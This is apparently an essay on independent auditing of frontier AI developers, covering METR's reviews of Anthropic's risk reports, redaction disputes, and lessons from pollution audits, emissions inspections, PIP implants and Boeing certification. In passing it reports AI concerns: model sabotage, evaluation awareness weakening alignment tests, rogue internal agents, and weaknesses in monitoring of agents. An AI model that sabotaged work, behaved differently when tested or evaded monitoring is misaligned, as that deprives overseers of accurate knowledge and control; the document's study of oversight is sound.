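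Testing on the live internet makes the results more realistic but puts other people's systems at risk without their consent. AISI's later test of GPT-6 Astra used a simulated internet, which avoided that risk but made the results harder to interpret. Evaluators have no good reason to put outsiders at risk when they could answer the same question with a simulation.

Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models after the breaches. It lifted the pause at the end of August and introduced new rules for outside testers (ITPro, *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*). In an initial check of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside them. But attackers had targeted METR itself, stealing a key for using public AI models in March and probing its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information,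 but the attacks lend some weight to the security objection to deeper access.

### METR's investigation of the Anthropic breaches

On 9 September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate the four breaches. METR would have eight weeks, with an option to extend, compared with six days on site at OpenAI. It could also read transcripts from outside the period of the breaches, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. These terms would let METR look for the kind of broader pattern it couldn't investigate at OpenAI.

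The first eight weeks were due to end in early November, but METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on the breaches. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is about the speed of the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that it is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

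## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's November assessment was the latest in a series of reviews at Anthropic that began in October 2025. Most of the others examined risk reports, in which a developer presents evidence and arguments about how much risk its models pose. Readers can see from the series whether Anthropic's later reports dealt with METR's earlier criticisms, and how much the company let METR publish as the subject became more sensitive.

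### Two reviews of sabotage risk

Anthropic released the first report in autumn 2025 as practice for obligations it might later adopt under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

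Anthropic gave METR both full and redacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer needs both to judge whether the missing passages would change a reader's mind. Anthropic also argued that its conclusion would hold for future models within certain limits. Reviewing this claim was more like judging a forecast, because an outside reviewer can assess whether those limits are sensible but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet.

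In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. It judged the risk low but wanted deeper analysis. METR was concerned that evaluation awareness had made Anthropic's alignment tests less reliable, and that the tests might have missed some misbehaviour.

METR (2026) used Anthropic's evidence along with its own estimate of the model's time horizon and early results from tests it had not released. METR had measured the time horizon separately from this review, so Anthropic had not picked that evidence to support its case.

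METR (2026) published two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, one of the version dated 11 February and one of a version it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version, and promised another review if any further change affected its opinion. Anthropic could correct the report, but readers could still compare the two reviews to see METR's original objections.

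### The May review: the right conclusion on inadequate evidence

METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

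Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR had also found in its own earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

METR found a counting error too. One person had left a question blank, and Anthropic's summary counted the missing answer as a negative one.

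A made-up example shows how much this kind of error can matter. Suppose 20 employees answer a survey and none of them thinks the model could replace a researcher. If they are a random sample of the staff, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 15% on the share of all staff who think it could. If one of the 20 answers is really a blank, the bound barely changes. But if that person would have said yes, the bound rises to about 22%, and Anthropic could no longer report that everyone agreed.

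The error was probably less serious than the flaws in the survey's design, and it may well have been accidental. But it seems to have favoured Anthropic's conclusion, and the public could hardly have noticed it from a summary. External auditors are good at catching mistakes like this if they can see the underlying survey responses.

METR's objection to the reasoning was more important. Anthropic's argument was about models that could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could automate all of the work, and that this could also contribute to the danger. A lab whose researchers work twice as fast with AI will reach dangerous capabilities sooner, even if it still needs all of its researchers. An auditor who only confirmed the claims in the report would have missed this, because Anthropic had made no claim about it, so this part of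 the review was a modest example of proactive risk identification.

METR wrote that if it relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably disagree with the conclusion. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The test results are better evidence than the lack of reports, because Anthropic might not have announced it if a model had automated research inside the company.

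This evidence also came too late to justify what Anthropic had written in February. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its argument would have been a poor way to tell when that changed, because a small survey that can't distinguish a modest speed-up from a large one may produce the same reassuring result for the next model.

METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and more finely graded answers. It also wanted Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning of AI progress. As in March, METR published a second review that addressed expected revisions to the report, but it advised readers to consult the first, which covered the text it originally received.

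In the updated review, METR noted that the report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, which Anthropic summarised without publishing the underlying material. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A reader who looks only for redactions can therefore overestimate how open a report is, because a company can withhold just as much by leaving evidence out.

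### The same approach at four companies

Reviewing one company's risk report does not show whether the whole industry is safe. In late 2025, METR (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry. It first tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

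METR studied the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission or control. Assessing each company as a whole includes these internal agents, which helps avoid the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues describe. METR (2026) also had a researcher test Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents from inside the company, and found weaknesses that it thought would be very hard for current models to exploit.

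The assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. This gives readers less reason to suspect that one company looked safer than another only because it had redacted more, but it doesn't help them judge companies that did not take part.

### What Anthropic said in August

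In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic publicly discussed the partial speed-up that METR had raised in May. The company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's criticism may have contributed to this change, or the speed-up may have become too large to leave out.

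METR read both the public version of the report and a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

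METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was not false, and the company had some reason to think its central estimate was too high. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe a speed-up of 20% or 97%, and the public version left out Anthropic's view that the true figure might already be above 2. A fact-checker with only the public report would have found nothing wrong, but METR could see the problem because it had read text that Anthropic did not expect the public to see.

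In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. Such thresholds are useful only if companies report honestly when they are close to one, including when they aren't sure whether they have crossed it.

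The review came out nearly four months after the date of the models it assessed. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice its earlier rate, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in more than seven months. As development speeds up, a review that takes the same time to write goes out of date sooner.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could also have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so, according to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

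### How METR estimated the acceleration

On 5 November, METR published a second report, on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. AI that greatly speeds up its own development could gain dangerous capabilities suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the question from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks, far more than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had at OpenAI.

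The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of the information it had access to. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and efficiency, headcounts, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

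Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It could look at sample tasks and ask the staff who knew the data best what the scores meant, but it could not rerun the tests. Its conclusions therefore depended on Anthropic recording and sharing the scores accurately.

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI developed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. If it had risen 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after, for example, the acceleration would be 1.9 times.

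| What METR looked at | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores for Anthropic's models since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same comparison under other reasonable analysis choices | No single figure | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The comparison with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | None given |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic's pace in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About twice as fast | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |

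The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the index estimate, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out choices such as which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index alone therefore can't establish that progress has doubled, and METR also relied on other evidence for its overall judgement.

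METR gave two possible explanations for why the ratio was 1.4, rather than 1.9, when it included every developer. One is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would inflate the ratio. If the recent rate is correct, the earlier rate would have to be about 36% higher than measured to bring 1.9 down to 1.4. The other is that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

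Adding information about unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi. More importantly, someone who looked only at released models could have explained the data as a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had finished training three more internal models between July and October. These newer models made a lasting change in pace more plausible. Outsiders who rely on public releases would see such a change late or not at all.

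According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes its finding somewhat more credible. It is less clear whether the finding suited Anthropic. Rapid progress may appeal to investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also supports the argument of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the industry should slow down. But few companies would want an outsider to say that they may have crossed a warning threshold without announcing it.

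### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, but was substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas with AI's help.

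METR's estimate of a doubling measures something different from the "factor of 2" in Anthropic's August report. METR compared Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its earlier pace, while Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without that contribution would have been 1.2, so AI made research about 1.7 times as fast. This rough calculation ignores any help AI was already giving before October 2025, but it shows that METR's doubling does not by itself contradict what Anthropic said in August. METR based its criticism of the August report on Anthropic's private figures.

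In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, Anthropic's models would not necessarily improve 12 times as fast, because much of the development time may be spent on steps AI can't speed up, such as waiting for a training run to finish. If AI made 55% of the process 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be only about twice as fast.

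METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop capabilities from advancing over the next 12 months. But its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it was not confident in its final assessment. As at OpenAI, a shorter investigation could have led METR to be confident in a wrong conclusion.

As part of the assessment, METR had been due to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and making models safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The division would have been unusually useful for outsiders to know, because it's an expensive choice that a company can't easily fake with a policy document. Dropping the check shows that Anthropic could still narrow the scope after the work had started, though it doesn't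 show that the answer was embarrassing.

METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. This is a reasonable precaution, but such conflicts are likely to recur because AI companies want to hire the kind of people qualified to audit them.

### What Anthropic redacted

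Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both November reports. For the assessment of acceleration, METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

As partial protection for METR, the agreement let it say whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on what was removed. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The material it could not discuss included estimates of progress in training methods, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

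A redaction statement is most useful when the reviewer can say in it that nothing important is missing, as METR did for the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report. In the assessment of acceleration, METR disclosed that its conclusions rested on evidence readers couldn't see. That is much better than letting readers think they had seen all the evidence, but they still can't judge whether METR interpreted the unpublished evidence correctly.

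METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. METR's team was not unanimous. If the hidden evidence clearly supported one conclusion, the redactions would matter less, because a reader who trusted METR's honesty and basic competence could accept its word. thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be so, but the disagreement among people who saw the evidence is a reason for caution.

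In the statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. Anthropic had made a similar argument in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), where it said that some safety-relevant information could also help malicious actors.

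The second reason is serious. If a new training method doubles the pace of research at one company, describing it in a safety report could double the pace at several others. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced a particular decision. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack described the same pressure. It is strongest when the auditor reviews redactions, which is where readers most need the auditor to challenge the company.

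### Publishing conclusions or publishing evidence

Six weeks before the November reports, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued for a different standard in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra says evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but would not have to trust their judgement on difficult questions.

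Cotra thinks it is too early to focus on "verifying" what AI companies say about the risk of losing control of AI, because most of their claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses about risk and look for evidence, as scientists do. The May review supports her argument, because its most important criticism was about a possibility that Anthropic had overlooked.

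Cotra argues that publishing evidence would also help people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't easily tell a careful investigation from a lenient one, and companies can choose the more lenient evaluator. Outside scientists could also help set safety standards, and they have less to gain from rapid progress than a company's employees do.

Finally, she argues that companies would learn from one another. They find it hard to share details privately for legal and social reasons, so their researchers learn what competitors do about safety mainly from published reports. Her proposal conflicts most directly with Anthropic's position on this point, because Anthropic redacted the November assessment to keep other developers from learning from it.

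The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly thinking of different information. Everyone is probably safer if competitors copy a better way of monitoring AI agents, but may be less safe if they copy a faster training method. Cotra's case is therefore strong for evidence about safeguards and weaker for evidence about what speeds up research. But METR's question in November was about the speed of research, so much of the evidence it needed was the kind with the best case for secrecy. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some information to protect companies' intellectual property.

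METR says that the November assessment did not achieve transparency about evidence, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. A second evaluator could partly remedy this by studying the unredacted evidence and publishing its own conclusion. Readers still couldn't check the evidence, but they would learn whether other experts shared METR's interpretation. thezvi goes further and supports having the US Congress subpoena the full report.

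Anthropic has since agreed to narrower rights to redact the work of the METR team that it began giving employee-like access in October 2026. It can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. How much the new terms improve on the old ones will depend on what counts as "narrowly defined", since a conclusion can depend on a single redacted number.

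## Who pays the auditor: the pollution experiment in Gujarat

METR has acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticises a company's redactions. Auditors in many industries face similar pressure, because the companies they examine choose and pay them. The best evidence on how much this distorts their reports comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the terms on which auditors worked at a random half of the plants and compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

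### Readings just below the limit

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid an auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, sample air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The written rules seemed strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

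In practice, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about $480 per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly $800. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% above it. Honest readings could also cluster there if plants spent just enough on pollution control to comply, or if the regulator had set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. Duflo and colleagues therefore sent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits. These "back-checks"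 found only 19% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 59% above it.

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Some auditors apparently wrote down a figure just under the limit by default, whether the plant actually polluted more or less than that.

Vehicle inspections show a similar pattern. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found a sharp break in emissions results at the legal limit. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

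### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half entered a reformed system for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, so plants could not choose their auditor or replace one who gave them a bad report. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee of about $900 that covered the work and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.

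In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned about $700. Average pay stayed the same.

At the end of the second year, engineers back-checked plants in both groups. The table combines the results for all pollutants.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
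|---|---|---|
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, they caught about 35% of violations under the old system and 86% under the new one. Of the readings auditors reported as compliant, 34% were over the limit under the old system and 8% under the new one.

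Plants in both groups knew when the auditor was coming and could have run cleaner that day. This might explain part of the gap between the auditors' readings and the back-checks, but it can't explain why the gap was so much smaller in the reformed group.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at plants in the reformed group than at the other plants. The reform therefore did not work just by attracting more honest auditors. This is perhaps the most useful finding for anyone designing audits, because it suggests that an auditor's reputation for integrity is a poor predictor of how it will report when a client can replace it.

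### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could easily have been chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group strongly influenced the average. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimated difference to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the plants had records of violations.

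The share of readings within the limit rose by 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The plants that cut their pollution were mostly the worst polluters, and they still ended up above the limit. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It warned plants of closure or cut off their electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over 10 times the limit. Better audits therefore reduced pollution mainly at plants the regulator was likely to punish.

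Duflo and colleagues very tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300. Even if the benefit estimate is several times too high, the reform would still have been worth its cost.

### Which change mattered most?

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the individual changes because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants.

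Some of the changes may also do little on their own. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings, or pass some of the money back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business, which could offset the effect of back-checks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the samples.

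Accuracy pay started a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but when the new pay began it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Pollution itself probably didn't jump then, so auditors seem to have become more truthful. But the researchers also showed auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings, and learning that they were being scored could have had an effect even without the money.

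Back-checks may have improved the accuracy of reports on their own. Near the end of the experiment, engineers began checking some plants under the old system without telling auditors in advance. Auditors who had recently had one of these plants checked then reported more accurately at other plants under the old system. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

### Factories and garages

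*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations (an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5) when the factory or its agent paid them than when the company buying its goods did. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before.

Nobody randomised who paid for the audits that Short and colleagues studied. But they compared audits of the same factory at different times, and buyers nearly always decided who would pay, apparently without regard to the factory's record, which strengthens the comparison. They had no back-checks, so they could count the violations that auditors reported but not those the auditors missed.

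The effect is also much smaller than in Gujarat, possibly because all these auditors worked for a single large firm, which had a reputation to protect with many buyers. Duflo and colleagues think reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but they add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) shows more clearly what happens when customers choose their inspector. It analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages in New York State. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles led a garage to pass about one more in every 100 cars that should have failed. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

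Competition for customers seems to explain the higher pass rates at garages in busy areas better than other causes, such as garages learning tricks from their neighbours. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had little effect on cars built from 2001 onwards, whose tests were harder to manipulate. New garages, which most needed customers, responded about four times as strongly to competition as established ones.

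This leniency arose even though New York fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete on price. The state also inspected every garage at least once in 2010 and revoked 66 licences. An average garage tested roughly 600 cars a year, so this was far lighter checking than in Gujarat. Still, the case suggests that a fixed fee and occasional inspections don't remove the pressure to be lenient if customers can go elsewhere.

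Vehicle inspections in Chile provide similar evidence. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found that false reporting appeared as soon as an area had competing inspectors. Giving each area to a single inspector lowered approval rates and emissions without making the service worse. Inspectors could still compete for the right to serve an area.

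### How far this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors, and frontier AI differs from Gujarat's factories in several ways. Anyone with the right instruments can remeasure a plant's pollution and compare it with a numerical limit, but AI developers mostly write their own thresholds, and deciding whether a model has crossed one often takes judgement.

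Duflo and colleagues also had data from enough plants in Gujarat to reveal a pattern, with hundreds of readings and a second measurement of each. A single number close to a threshold, such as Anthropic's private estimate of a speed-up just below 2, is weak evidence of anything.

Qualified auditors are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would examine, and that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. They suggest public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. The AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to please the company.

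Of the Gujarat reforms, payment from a central pool would be the easiest to apply to AI audits, because it doesn't require many auditors or an agreed threshold. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposes such a fund, or having a regulator choose the auditor. The proposal would go further than Brundage and colleagues' rule that payment must not depend on the result. Under that rule, a developer could pay a fixed fee and still hire a more lenient auditor next time.

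A central pool would also have to guarantee auditors access to models and data, because AI companies can reward auditors with access as well as money. Even an unpaid evaluator such as METR needs that access. If a fund paid the auditors but developers still decided who got access, and how much, the developers would keep most of their influence.

Having someone other than the developer choose the auditor also looks practical. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends giving early access to outside auditors whom the developer did not select. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) considers a system in which a public body appoints private auditors. It expects this system to reduce conflicts of interest, but also to cause delays that could limit the supply of audits. It also notes that private auditors might have worse access than a government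 body would. An appointed auditor could still have a conflict of interest if it sold other services to the same company.

Choosing auditors at random matters less. With only three or four qualified auditors, a developer would soon know them all, and a public body might do better to match their skills to the model. Reassigning auditors every year would also waste what they had learned. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack corrected a basic misunderstanding only on their third visit, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a complicated business. But returning auditors reported slightly fewer violations in the factory study, which is a reason to replace them after a few years.

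Competition for the customer's business made inspectors lenient in these studies. Several auditors could examine the same AI model without that competition if the developer chose none of them, so the Chilean result doesn't necessarily support a single auditor for the whole industry. AISI's and OpenAI's conflicting results on GPT-6 Astra show why a second set of tests is worth having.

Back-checks could work for only some findings of AI audits. A second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests or confirm that a jailbreak works, if the developer keeps the same version of the model available. It would be less able to check an overall judgement about risk, since competent teams can disagree in good faith. Even METR alone produced widely differing estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

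A larger share of AI audits would also need to be back-checked. If each audit has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who makes ten visits has about an 11% chance of avoiding them all, while one who audits a single frontier model each year has about a 50% chance of avoiding them for three years. With so few audits, a public body could afford to back-check part of every one.

Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest of the four changes to transfer to AI audits. A judgement that a catastrophe is very unlikely can't be scored the way engineers scored pollution readings. Paying auditors to agree with a second team could also discourage them from reporting something the other team missed.

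Planting flaws could partly solve this problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A public body could do this by occasionally giving auditors a model with a known flaw, as researchers do in auditing games, and paying more to those who find it. It would also have to include sound models, or auditors could earn the bonus by raising false alarms. Even then, the bonus would reward auditors only for finding the kinds of flaw that someone had thought to plant.

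## Certified but unsafe: PIP breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

Many of the auditors in Gujarat reported false readings, but even an accurate auditor can pass a dangerous product if customers get something different from what the auditor examined. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. Boeing made a flight-control function on its 737 MAX much stronger late in development, but some safety documents still described the weaker version. Both products had passed the outside checks that the law required.

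### What TÜV Rheinland examined

In the EU, private certifiers called notified bodies check high-risk medical devices before they go on sale. A government authorises each notified body, but the manufacturer chooses and pays it, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, the rules of the time required the notified body to audit the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its written procedures for designing, making and inspecting its products. The audit included a factory visit. The notified body also had to examine a dossier describing the implant's design. After approving both, it had to return periodically to check that the manufacturer was still following its procedures.

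None of this required anyone to cut open an implant from the production line. A manufacturer could therefore hold a valid certificate for one implant and sell another. The notified body could arrive unannounced, order tests and demand any information it needed, but it was mostly free to decide whether to do so.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, argued in court that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using an approved silicone.

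Advance notice gave PIP time to prepare. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV Rheinland. Unannounced visits alone might not have been enough, though, because an inspector who reads the same procedures will probably reach the same conclusion. Invoices are harder to fake convincingly, since the supplier has copies. Even on an announced visit, an auditor could have used them to compare the amount of approved silicone PIP bought with the number of implants it sold.

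The French medicines regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants increased, and found that PIP had used industrial silicone. Those reports gave the regulator a reason for suspicion that TÜV Rheinland may have lacked, but they existed only because the implants were already failing inside patients.

### What the courts said about the certifier's duties

Two German courts rejected Schmitt's €40,000 claim against TÜV Rheinland. The appeal court held that the certifier's work was not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's top court to interpret the rules.

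Unlike the appeal court, the Court of Justice of the European Union said the purpose of certification was to protect patients. But it found that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. If there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the certifier had to take all necessary steps. The court said national law determines when patients can claim compensation.

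Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* correctly predicted that certifiers' liability would differ between countries. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, while a French appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent towards other patients.

The EU court's reading is reasonable, since the rules said certifiers "may" make unannounced visits. Most manufacturers are presumably not committing fraud, and testing every product would be expensive. But a duty to act on evidence does little good if the certifier never looks where the evidence would be, and TÜV Rheinland hadn't read the invoices that might have made it suspicious.

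In 2013, the European Commission advised notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits, noting that there was no "established practice" for them, according to the text reproduced by Lexaris. The EU's medical device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires notified bodies to visit unannounced at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices, or of material from the production process, against the approved design.

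The sample test is probably the more important change, because it compares the product directly with the certificate. But at the minimum rate of one surprise visit every five years, a manufacturer that cheats for ten years would face only about two. If each visit had an independent 50% chance of exposing the fraud, there would be a 25% chance that neither did, and patients would receive the product in the meantime.

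### How Boeing's staff came to check Boeing's aircraft

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can use it. The FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, the organisation that did this had about 1,500 people, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, including 24 engineers.

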